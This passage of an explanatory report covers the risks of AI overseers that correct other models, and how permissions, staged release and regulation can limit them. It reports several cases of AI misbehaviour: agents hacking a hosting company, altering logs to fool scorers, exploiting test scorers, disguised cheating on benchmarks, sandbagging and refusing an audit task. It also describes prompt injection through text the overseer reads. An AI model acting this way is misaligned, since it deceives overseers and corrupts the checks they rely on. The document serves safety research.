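The last of these bears directly on write access, whose main benefit is faster repair. Even extremely fast repairs only reduce the uncooperative share to about 8%, because developers can't fix faults they haven't noticed. An overseer that protected faulty models would hide some faults and stop finding others. One with an unintentional blind spot would add to leakage instead.

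Observed misbehaviour is a useful but limited warning sign in this model. EleutherAI ran the model many times with different plausible values, and 35% of the runs ended well. Among runs where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI labour equalled human labour, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of runs where it was higher. But every good run had a bad counterpart whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely, so low observed misbehaviour can't prove that things are going well. EleutherAI recommends keeping old AI models and retesting them with newer methods to estimate how much the original tests missed.

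One objection to a simple model is that deceptive AI would break the regularities it relies on. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* replies that deception distorts measurements first, and that the underlying rates of leakage and reproduction are harder to disturb. This is plausible, but EleutherAI has to estimate those rates largely from the same measurements and acknowledges that better evidence could easily overturn several of the values it uses.

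The 25% figure also assumes that all misbehaviour spreads to later models, which EleutherAI says is not true today. If only a tenth of it spread, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5%. However, the calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that developers never "correct" a cooperative system by mistake. An overseer with write access could easily do that, and the calculation cannot account for the resulting harm.

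## Corrupted correction: faulty evidence, faulty measures and faulty overseers

A corrupted correction makes a model worse, or only makes it look better, because something went wrong before the overseer changed the weights. Suppose an overseer reads and scores last week's conversations, concludes that the assistant gave 300 bad answers, chooses training examples and retrains it. A mistake in reading the conversations affects the scores and then the choice of examples, and the training algorithm cannot detect it.

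### How well AI auditors read long records

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing, and had meant to keep apart, exchanged messages on a board they had set up without permission. About 700 of them then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI into what the agents had done. The investigators had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so even if each record were only that long, reading them all would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents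 under investigation.

These AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. They made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. Semafor describes an analyst that failed to identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as clearly malicious. A second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", meaning the agents' own message board. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They noticed no lies by the analysts but weren't confident they would have detected one. An overseer that read records this way and then wrote training examples could teach the next model that another agent's approval excuses using stolen credentials.

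The records can also be false. About 7% of those in the investigation contained entries that agents had altered to disguise their actions. All the alterations the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They were meant to fool an automated scorer rather than people, but that is still a problem if the overseer is an automated scorer.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, had five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, audit records in which METR's human reviewers had already labelled the misbehaviour. At a threshold where they wrongly flagged 5% of records without misbehaviour, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused the task, at least with METR's original prompt. Most of the sandbagging came from models that researchers had told to sabotage their work,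 so the auditors might do better or worse with a model that sandbags unprompted.

These are good results, but a 5% false-alarm rate is high when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records contain sandbagging. The auditor would flag 80 of them, along with 495 records that contain none. An overseer that retrained the model after every flag would therefore be correcting good behaviour about six times out of seven.

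Hall and Thompson consider such auditors more useful for estimating how common a problem is than for catching every case. In this example the auditor flags 5.75% of all records, so the company can estimate the true share as (5.75 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 1%. This estimate is sensitive to the auditor's false-alarm rate. If that rate were really 4% instead of 5%, the same flags would imply a share of 2.3%.

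Human readers can make up for some of these weaknesses. When Anthropic tried its pre-release audit on three saboteur models, the AI auditor working alone identified only one. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts that had scored highest for concerning behaviour.

### Approvals from tired reviewers

Companies also train models on people's approvals. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that approvals become worse evidence as people give more of them. People who have to approve many agent actions in a row stop reading closely, and over time they lose practice at the underlying work. A model trained on their approvals learns what tired people accept, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make close reading even less likely.

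Suppose an agent proposes 100 plans, 20 of them flawed. An alert reviewer approves 76 of the good plans and two of the flawed ones. A tired reviewer approves 78 good plans and 14 flawed ones. The share of approved plans with a flaw rises from under 3% to 15%, even though the rise in the approval rate from 78% to 92% looks like progress. The agent also learns less about quality from the tired reviewer's approvals, because the gap between the approval rates for good and flawed plans falls from 85 percentage points to 27.5.

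Mitchell and colleagues predict this loop from studies of its parts, such as findings that users prefer and trust sycophantic models, but they haven't observed the whole loop in a model. They suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them, and watching for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay the same. A company could use the results to decide which approvals are worth training on.

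### When a correction changes who is left to complain

A learner can also improve its score by changing the people or data that the score comes from. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Their main example is a content recommender, which can raise its score by predicting users' tastes better, as its designers want, or by making those tastes easier to predict.

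Suppose the assistant has 1,000 users and the company scores its overseer by the share of users who complain. A hundred of the users are nurses and others with hard medical questions. Thirty of these complain, and 18 of the other 900 do too, so the rate is 4.8%. The overseer then tightens the medical filter. Eighty of the hundred leave, and half of the remaining 20 complain. The rate falls to 28 in 920, or about 3%, although the change helped nobody.

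The overseer doesn't have to plan this. If it tries many corrections and keeps the ones with the best scores, it will tend to keep this one. Krueger and colleagues showed something similar in a small game where the choice with the highest immediate reward lowers the reward in the next round. Learners designed to care only about the current round should always make that choice. But when an outer process repeatedly copied the highest-scoring learners, they learned to give up immediate reward for higher rewards in later rounds.

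Krueger and colleagues propose moving learners between environments so that none benefits from conditions it created. A company could similarly score each overseer on users whom a different overseer has been serving. It could also keep the nurse's question in a fixed set of tests, so that the question remains there after the nurse has left.

### Rewards that differ from the truth

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe faulty measurement formally in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Each state s of the world has a true reward, but the learner sees only

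observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s))

The corruption function C_s leaves the reward unchanged in most states and inflates it in some. The learner can't tell from a high reward whether the state is excellent or the measurement is broken. Everitt and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about where the corruption lies, any strategy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible strategy.

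A harder search for high scores can make this worse, because broken measurements produce some of the highest scores. Suppose an overseer makes 1,000 versions of an assistant. Ten are worthless but score 100 because of a fault in the test. The other 990 have accurate scores spread evenly from 0 to 90. An overseer that always takes the top score will release a worthless version. If it picks at random from the top 100, it has a 90% chance of releasing a good version, and the good versions in that group have an average quality of about 86. Everitt and colleagues recommend this method, called quantilisation, when corrupted states are few. Evidence from a second source is better where the company can get it, because quantilisation still releases a worthless version one time in ten in this example.

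In reward tampering, the learner interferes with the measurement of its own performance. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes changes to the rule that computes the reward from changes to the information the rule uses. An overseer rewarded for reducing complaints could redefine what counts as a complaint, or delete complaints before they are counted. One safeguard is to make the overseer judge every plan by its current rule. Redefining complaints then gains it nothing, because users are still complaining by the current definition. But this safeguard can also give the overseer an incentive to stop people from improving the rule, so designers also have to make it ignore how a new rule would affect its later choices.

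People can disagree about a measure even when no one has tampered with it. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, and found that the estimate depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) puts the estimate at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. An overseer that counted cheating as success when rewarding models would train them to cheat.

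### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The April 2026 study that preceded the August one on known faults shows how hard it is to build a measure that agents can't exploit. Wen and colleagues gave nine agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, a problem much like that of an overseer with poor judgement. A weak model labels the training data, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from the labels without learning the mistakes. The researchers scored each method by the performance gap recovered:

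PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the best score is 80%, a student that scores 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97, and a student that scores 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23.

The study's main results came from a task of judging which of two chat replies people prefer, with a teacher model of half a billion weights and a student model of four billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 after five more days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. They did best when each started from a different, deliberately vague idea. Without these ideas, they soon settled on similar methods but still reached almost three times the researchers' score.

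The agents' best method also worked on mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, and less well on code, with 0.47. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls the method tested on Sonnet 4 the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78. The agents' best method may therefore be untested at that scale.

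The agents also exploited the tests in ways no researcher had predicted. Some found patterns in the data that gave away likely answers, so they no longer needed the teacher. Others extracted information about the answers from the scoring service, which they could use as often as they liked. When the researchers patched the tests, the agents found new ways to exploit them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught exploiting the tests, but some shortcuts also worked on the harder questions meant to expose such shortcuts.

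Unlimited scoring also makes the 0.97 weaker evidence. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents could, in effect, optimise against the held-out test. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence because the agents developed both methods on chat data.

### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents retrain models for a wider range of tasks. An agent receives a model that has had only pretraining, and has one GPU and ten hours to improve its score on one benchmark. The agent may use almost any method but must not train on the test questions or hand in a different model. The full set combines four models with seven benchmarks, from school mathematics to health advice. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer scores and presents its own system, in which separate agents propose, carry out and analyse one change at a time.

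| Who trained the models | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody: pretraining only | 7.5% |
| Nobody, but with examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| TrainExplorer | 39.0% |
| The models' own developers | 51.1% |

The best agent closed 36% of the gap between the pretrained models and the developers' own versions in March 2026, and 72% by November. That is fast progress, but the second row suggests that much of the early gain came from better formatting. A pretrained model can often answer a question but doesn't format the answer as the scorer expects. Putting a few examples in the prompt adds almost 11 points without any training, and the best agent in March scored only five points higher than that.

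Agents can also beat a model's developers on a single benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a Google model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own version scored 67%. But the agent was training for that one test, while Google was building a general assistant. An overseer that reports only the benchmark it optimised could make a narrow model look better overall.

An AI judge checked the runs for cheating and gave any run that cheated the untrained model's score. In an extended evaluation, it flagged training on test material 23 times. Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, received 12 of those flags in 84 runs, and in one case it had tried to disguise the copying. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding such shortcuts. That fits the result for Opus but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second and had no flags.

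In another run, an agent noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with an outside service, then did so about four and a half hours later. The rule had probably dropped out of the text the agent could see. An overseer that works for days could lose track of its own restrictions in the same way.

### Faults that are hard to measure

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* concerns tasks that have no clear criterion of success and on which people's judgement is consistently wrong. Examples include deciding whether a good score on an honesty test means that a model is honest, and combining many findings into a verdict that a model is safe. Findings that share a false assumption can all be wrong, so having many of them may add little. The section on collusion describes the same problem with similar checkers.

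The paper argues that people will find an AI's errors on such tasks harder to spot than a colleague's. Training on human approval removes only the errors reviewers notice. AI also makes mistakes that a person probably wouldn't, such as giving a test file a name that lets the model tell it is being tested. If AI also designs the measure, the measure's flaws will affect every correction that relies on it. Scientists usually recover from mistakes by trying again, but a company that releases a dangerous model by mistake may not be able to.

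Some of this already happens with easier work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. People can catch these errors fairly easily in code, but they would have more trouble catching a false claim that an experiment shows a model is honest.

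Wen and colleagues reply that agents can already do research with measurable results, which frees people to work on the rest. The August study supports this, since its agents improved the models on all ten faults. Anthropic adds that better methods of learning from weak teachers might later train agents to judge vaguer work. That suggestion is less convincing, because a company can't confirm that a skill has carried over to tasks it can't reliably grade.

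The two sides disagree partly about how many of a model's important faults people can measure, and nobody has a good estimate. Both think designing and judging the tests is the hard part. Automated correction of the assistant is reasonable when people have written a varied set of dangerous requests and can tell a proper refusal from a bad one. It is much harder to check whether the right requests were chosen for the set. An overseer that both chooses the requests and makes the corrections could be very efficient at correcting the assistant for the wrong things.

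### Training on the alarm

A developer with a good detector for a fault such as deception will be tempted to use it as a reward. A model trained until the detector stops flagging it may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in ways the detector misses, and the detector gives a clean result in both cases.

Let b be the share of models that are bad, c the share of bad models the detector catches, and f the share of good models it wrongly flags. After a clean result, the chance that the model is bad is

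b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Suppose 10% of models are bad and the detector flags 5% of good ones. The table shows 1,000 models, first with a detector that catches 90% of the bad ones, then after training has cut that rate to 30%.

| | Catches 90% | Catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad models flagged | 90 | 30 |
| Good models flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Bad models passed | 10 | 70 |
| Good models passed | 855 | 855 |
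| Chance that a passed model is bad | 1.2% | 7.6% |

Flags have fallen from 135 to 75, which looks like an improvement, although just as many models are bad.

In practice, training on the detector should also make some models better. If it halved the share of bad models, from 10% to 5%, a model with a clean result would still have a 3.7% chance of being bad. Getting that chance back to 1.2% would require cutting the share of bad models to about 1.6%. Training on the detector can therefore be worthwhile, but the company then needs another way to measure how many bad models remain, because it can no longer use the detector for this. In several experiments, models trained against a detector learned to continue the bad behaviour in forms the detector missed. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* advises assessors to analyse whether a developer's training may have suppressed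 evidence of worse misalignment.

Rejecting flagged models does less harm than training on the flags. If the company discards each flagged model and makes a new one independently, the chance that the first model to pass is bad stays at 1.2%, however many it discards. The detector becomes less useful when the overseer uses its results to decide what to change. This can happen even without a training reward for avoiding flags, if the overseer adjusts the training data after each flag and tries again until the flag goes away.

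### An overseer under someone else's control

Anyone who misleads or takes over an overseer gains its power over the model. Computer scientists call the first case the confused deputy problem, after Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns written code into instructions a machine can run. It had permission to write to a protected folder that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user without that permission asked the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file. The compiler had no way to check whether the user was allowed to write there, so it overwrote the billing records.

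An overseer reads conversations, complaints and perhaps web pages, all of which outsiders can write. A user who tricks the overseer may change every later conversation, including other people's, rather than just get one bad answer from the assistant. The text could contain hidden instructions, which language models sometimes obey, or it could be false. Suppose the overseer loosens the assistant's restrictions when 2% of conversations include a complaint about refusals, and the usual rate is 1%. In a week with 100,000 conversations, an organised group could trigger the change with only about 1,000 fake ones, even if the overseer followed its procedure correctly.

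Taking control of the overseer is harder but gives the attacker more power. An attacker who alters its instructions or weights, or steals its login, can make changes that look like routine corrections in the logs. If the overseer could only report, the attacker would still have to persuade staff to act on its reports.

### Flaws that outlast the overseer

Removing a compromised overseer may not remove its effects. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described the classic case in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Programmers use one version of a compiler to build the next. Thompson explained how to alter a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program, and inserts both changes whenever it compiles a clean copy of the compiler. The attacker can then delete both changes from the source code, and every new compiler built with the altered one will still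 have the flaw.

Something similar could happen with models. Suppose someone alters an overseer so that it favours one company's products, and the overseer retrains the assistant to do the same. The developer discovers the fault, deletes the overseer and trains a new one, partly on the assistant's judgements. The new overseer may then learn the same preference, even though its specification doesn't mention it.

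Training copies flaws less faithfully than a compiler does. In most drift experiments that restarted from the original model each round, traits persisted or faded instead of growing. But an attacker could choose examples that pass a flaw on well, and a faint preference might be enough for the attacker's purpose.

David A. Wheeler found a way to check for Thompson's flaw. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source code again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. If the two match, the flaw can be present only if the unrelated compiler has it too. A developer could likewise have an unrelated overseer correct the same original model from the same specification. But even two honest overseers would produce different weights, so the developer could compare only the models' behaviour and would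 have to guess which questions might reveal a difference.

Cleaning up after an attack also takes much more work when the overseer has write access. Suppose a company learns in June that someone took control of its overseer in March. If the overseer could only report, staff would recheck three months of reports and any repairs based on them. If it could retrain the assistant, they would have to restore the version from before the attack, repeat every sound correction since then, and examine any other model that had learned from the assistant in the meantime. If staff can't tell from the logs when an attack began, they can't be sure which version to restore.

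## Limiting what an overseer may change

A company can reduce many of these risks by restricting what its overseer may change. Each restriction slows some corrections or takes up staff time, so the company has to decide which faults can wait for a person.

### Four arrangements for one assistant

Suppose the assistant's refusal setting x has reached +10, and it writes malware for anyone with a plausible story.

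| The overseer | What happens at x = +10 | What this prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reports | Staff read the report and design a repair | Changes that no person chose | Staff time for every repair, while the fault stays live |
| Proposes changes for approval | The overseer drafts a repair and a person accepts or rejects it | Bad changes that a reviewer can recognise | Reviewers' time, delay, and approvals given without reading |
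| Applies changes within preset bounds | It tightens the filter a little at once and asks permission for the rest | Large changes, and changes of a kind nobody planned for | Work to set the bounds, small mistakes inside them, slow repair of large faults |
| Changes anything | It retrains the assistant the same day | Only the harm done by waiting | Users may find its mistakes before staff do |

The difference between reporting and proposing can be small in practice. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that AI doesn't alter a company's legal responsibility when it only presents information, because a person makes the final decision. But they see a clear risk that people will approve whatever the AI suggests.

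Approval is also a weaker safeguard when the reviewer can't tell what a change will do. A person can read a new sentence in the assistant's instructions in a few seconds. But the best training set that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote for Opus had about 2,400 examples, which would take 20 hours to read at 30 seconds each. Even then, the reader could miss a trait hidden in harmless-looking text. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

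If preset bounds let the overseer move the filter by up to two points a day, it can move the filter by 60 points in a month. The company therefore also needs to limit the filter's total distance from a fixed reference, for example to five points from the last version that people approved. An organised group that tricked the overseer with fake complaints could then loosen the filter by five points at most before a person had to review it.

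A bound restricts only the quantity it applies to. If the overseer can retrain the model, a five-point limit on x still allows the assistant's honesty to change by any amount. Filters are easier to bound because they don't alter the model, which is a good reason to let an overseer adjust filters on its own but require approval for new weights.

An overseer allowed to change anything could rewrite the bounds, the tests and the specification. Even the agents in the August 2026 study had less freedom, since monitors approved their code and a separate evaluator scored the results.

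### Least privilege

The oldest of these ideas is the principle of least privilege, from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and user should have only the permissions their job requires. It was meant to guard against accidents as well as attacks, because a program can't damage what it has no permission to change.

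An overseer that responds to new tricks overnight needs to adjust a filter and perhaps restore earlier instructions, but it doesn't need to retrain anything. If a fault requires retraining, the company could give the overseer access to one copy of the weights for that job and withdraw that access afterwards.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) places limits on what an overseer may change outside the language model. For example, the file system that holds the training data could reject the overseer's login, which is safer than relying on an instruction that the overseer might forget.

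To apply least privilege, the company must know in advance what access the overseer's job requires. If it grants too little, the overseer will keep adding filters to a model that remains as permissive as before, and attackers will keep finding ways around the filters.

### Separating the people who write from the people who check

Businesses had a related rule long before computers. David Clark and David Wilson described it in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), using the example of a company buying goods. One employee orders the goods, another records their arrival, and another authorises payment. An employee who could do all three alone could pay an invented supplier for goods that never existed. With the duties separated, the fraud requires several people to conspire. Clark and Wilson also proposed that whoever certifies a procedure should not be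 allowed to run it.

Accountants apply the same idea to judgement. Their international code of ethics uses the term "self-review threat" for the risk that accountants won't properly evaluate their own work. In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 forbids an audit firm from keeping the books of a public company it audits. An AI overseer that grades an assistant it has retrained is also evaluating its own work.

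A company could divide the correction of its assistant like this:

| Job | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | Read conversations and flag bad answers | Change anything |
| Write the correction | Read flagged conversations and alter a copy of the assistant | See the held-out tests or touch the live version |
| Test the correction | Run the held-out tests and pass or reject the copy | Alter the copy |
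| Release the correction | Install a version that passed, or restore an earlier one | Alter a version or install an untested one |

The last job doesn't need AI. A short program that engineers have verified can do it.

Clark and Wilson relied on the fact that different people rarely make the same false entry unless they conspire. Copies of one model share blind spots, so assigning the four jobs to four copies of Claude would provide much less protection than the table suggests. The tester in particular should be a different model or use tests that people wrote.

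Dividing the work too finely could cause the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues found in teams of agents. A reasonable compromise would be to make one overseer responsible for tracking each fault until it is repaired and let it draft corrections, but leave testing and release to others.

### How a security monitor crashed the computers it protected

On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, a security monitor, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The sensor runs deep inside the operating system so that it can spot attacks. *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, which CrowdStrike published that August, explains the failure.

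CrowdStrike sent out two kinds of update. Customers could delay new versions of the sensor itself. Small files describing what the sensor should look for went to everyone at once, because attackers change their methods quickly.

In February 2024, a new version of CrowdStrike's sensor introduced a type of detection rule with 21 fields, but the code that supplied values to these rules mistakenly provided only 20. The first rules of this type had a wildcard in the last field, which would match anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required it. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value, it read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

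Several checks had missed the mistake. CrowdStrike's tests also used a wildcard in the last field. An automatic validator, separate from the people who wrote the rule, passed it because the validator relied on the same false assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. Earlier rules of the same type had worked in practice, which made the company more confident in the new one. CrowdStrike has since added a check on the number of values and begun testing new rules in the component that runs them.

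The files that caused the crash were configuration, not program code, and they went through a lighter release process. An overseer's edits to instructions and filters could easily be handled the same way. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a retailer that adjusts the scoring weights in a hiring tool through the vendor's own settings page. This may change the tool's risks even though its code and training data stay the same.

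### Staged release

CrowdStrike also decided to release these files in stages and let customers choose when to receive them. In a staged release, a small group gets the new version first, and the rest get it only if nothing goes wrong. If 1% of the affected computers had received the July file first, about 85,000 would have crashed.

A bad correction to an assistant may be harder to notice than a crash. Suppose the assistant has a million conversations a day, and the company gives the new version 1% of them. If this version gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000, the company has to wait three days for a 95% chance that at least one such answer occurs, and then someone has to recognise it. A rollout with stages of a few hours would catch a version that refuses everything but would probably miss this one.

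Longer stages find rarer faults, but they also add delay to the correcting loop, which lowers the largest safe gain.

### What rollback can't undo

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that already had it crashed before they could download the replacement. Staff had to start them in recovery mode, often one at a time, and delete the file by hand. About 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

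Reversing a change must not depend on the component that was changed. To restore the assistant, the company needs saved versions that the overseer can't delete, and a way to install them that works even when the overseer is broken or under someone else's control.

Restoring the old weights, even perfectly, affects only future answers. Suppose a bad version gives the wrong maximum dose of a painkiller in one conversation out of 2,000. If it handles 40,000 conversations an hour and stays live for six hours, 120 people are told the wrong dose. After restoring the old version, the company still has to find and warn them, which it can do only if it recorded which version produced each answer.

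If the bad version worked as an agent, it may also have sent emails, merged code or made payments. It may have left notes for later sessions, which the restored version will read as its own. Other models may have been trained on its answers or graded by it, and its conversations may be in the data for the next training run. A company that labels each training example with the version that produced it can at least remove the bad version's examples before they do more damage, but no one can recall malware that the bad version wrote for an attacker.

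### Changes that a US regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a predetermined change control plan, a close legal equivalent of preset bounds. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the planned changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and install them, and assess their effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. After approval, the maker can make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one.

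For example, the maker of a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could state how many images the maker will use, which held-out scans will test the result, and what share of bleeds the new version must find. IMDRF (2025), a proposed document from an international forum of medical device regulators, likewise calls for makers to specify changes and acceptance criteria in advance.

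According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), the December 2024 version of the FDA guidance recommended that a plan list only a limited number of changes and state whether each happens manually or automatically. The FDA thus allows for software that changes itself, provided that the maker can explain how it does so. The current version dates from August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still require a new submission.

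The guidance is not binding and covers only medical devices, so it would not normally apply to a general-purpose assistant. An overseer's company could still copy the method. Its plan might allow the overseer to move the filter by up to five points, require every new version to pass the nurse's question and 3,000 others, and describe what happens to users if the filter is wrong. Such a plan would be much harder to write for retraining, because nobody can list in advance what a few thousand new examples will change.

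### The European rules

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A company that substantially modifies one has to assess it again as if it were new. The European Commission's *Article 43* page describes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change doesn't count as substantial if the company specified it at the first assessment and documented it.

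The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That description could plausibly cover an assistant that an overseer retrains. According to CERRE, a Brussels research centre, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

CERRE notes that preapproved changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, but companies can choose how broad to make that assessment. A broad one avoids repeated assessments, but it also means approving many versions of the system that nobody has seen.

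Article 43 lets companies carry out the assessment themselves for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and education. The company that writes the bounds for its overseer may therefore also judge whether they are adequate. Auditors would call this a self-review threat, and it makes the European exception weaker than the American one, under which the FDA reviews the plan.

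Preapproval can also miss effects on other systems. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one AI system to rate patients' risk before surgery and another to monitor them afterwards, with alarms set according to those ratings. The first system's maker updates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The update slightly changes what the ratings mean, so the alarms may work less well even though nobody has changed the monitoring system.

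A general-purpose assistant usually has no first assessment to compare with, because it isn't high-risk until someone uses it for a high-risk purpose. A recruiter who builds a tool on it to rank applicants becomes responsible for the resulting system, but depends on an assistant that the developer's overseer may change every week.

Article 14 requires people to oversee high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues include retraining among the ways people can intervene and accept that technology may support them, but their definition of human oversight always includes at least one person who monitors the system and can step in. By that definition, an AI overseer can help with the duty in Article 14 but can't fulfil it. For systems that continue to learn, Article 15 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs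 influence later inputs. This requirement fits the case of an assistant learning from its own skewed answers quite well, but it is less clear whether it covers an overseer that oscillates because its evidence is old.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements. On that reading, an overseer allowed to change anything would be hard to use lawfully in a high-risk system unless it kept very good records.

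None of these requirements bind companies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, postponed Articles 14 and 15 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It left the exception for predetermined changes unchanged. Article 43 was not postponed, but it has little effect before those dates because it covers assessment against the postponed requirements. The technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still in development.

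Most high-risk systems already on the market when the Act's requirements take effect will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. An overseer that keeps redesigning an old system could therefore end its exemption.

### When waiting does more harm than a mistake

The best argument for write access is that a known fault keeps doing harm while the overseer waits for approval. A company can compare that harm with the risk of an unapproved change. Let H be the harm the fault does per hour, T the hours until approval, p the chance that the automatic change is bad, and C the cost of a bad change before someone undoes it. The overseer should act at once if

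H × T > p × C

Measuring harm in dollars is crude, but it makes the two sides comparable. In the first hypothetical case, a new trick for getting the assistant to produce malware spreads at night, and the overseer proposes adding a filter rule. In the second, the assistant refuses to answer nurses' questions about doses, and the overseer proposes retraining it.

| | Block a new trick with a filter | Retrain to reduce refusals |
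|---|---|---|
| Harm per hour, H | $2,000 | $100 |
| Hours until approval, T | 10 | 48 |
| Cost of waiting, H × T | $20,000 | $4,800 |
| Chance of a bad change, p | 5% | 5% |
| Cost of a bad change, C | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected cost of acting, p × C | $2,500 | $50,000 |
| Better choice | Act at once | Wait |

The overseer is equally reliable in both cases. The answers differ mainly because staff can remove a bad filter rule in the morning, while a badly retrained assistant may give harmful responses on subjects that nobody thinks to test. A company should therefore give even a trusted overseer write access only for particular kinds of change.

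The formula applies only if a reviewer would catch every bad change. If the reviewer catches only a share c, requiring approval saves p × c × C. The tired reviewer in the earlier example caught 30% of flawed plans. At that rate, requiring approval for the retraining would save $15,000, still more than the $4,800 cost of waiting. If reviewers caught less than about a tenth of the bad changes, the company would do better to improve the review or, failing that, skip it.

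The overseer can often block the trick at once with a temporary filter rule and propose a permanent repair for people to review in the morning. This keeps most of the benefit of speed, and the temporary rule can expire by itself if nobody renews it.

The overseer shouldn't estimate H during an emergency, because anyone who can flood it with complaints can make a fault look urgent and persuade it to act without waiting for approval. The company can avoid this by deciding in advance which kinds of change need approval.

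The chance of a bad change, p, is easier to estimate. A company can start by requiring the overseer to submit every change for approval, then count the bad proposals. In the filter case, letting the overseer act at once is better if p is below 40%, and six good proposals in a row would be enough to establish that p is this low with 95% confidence. In the retraining case, p would have to be below 0.48%, which would take about 620 good proposals in a row to establish. These counts are enough only if reviewers recognise bad proposals and the overseer is as careful when nobody has to approve its work.
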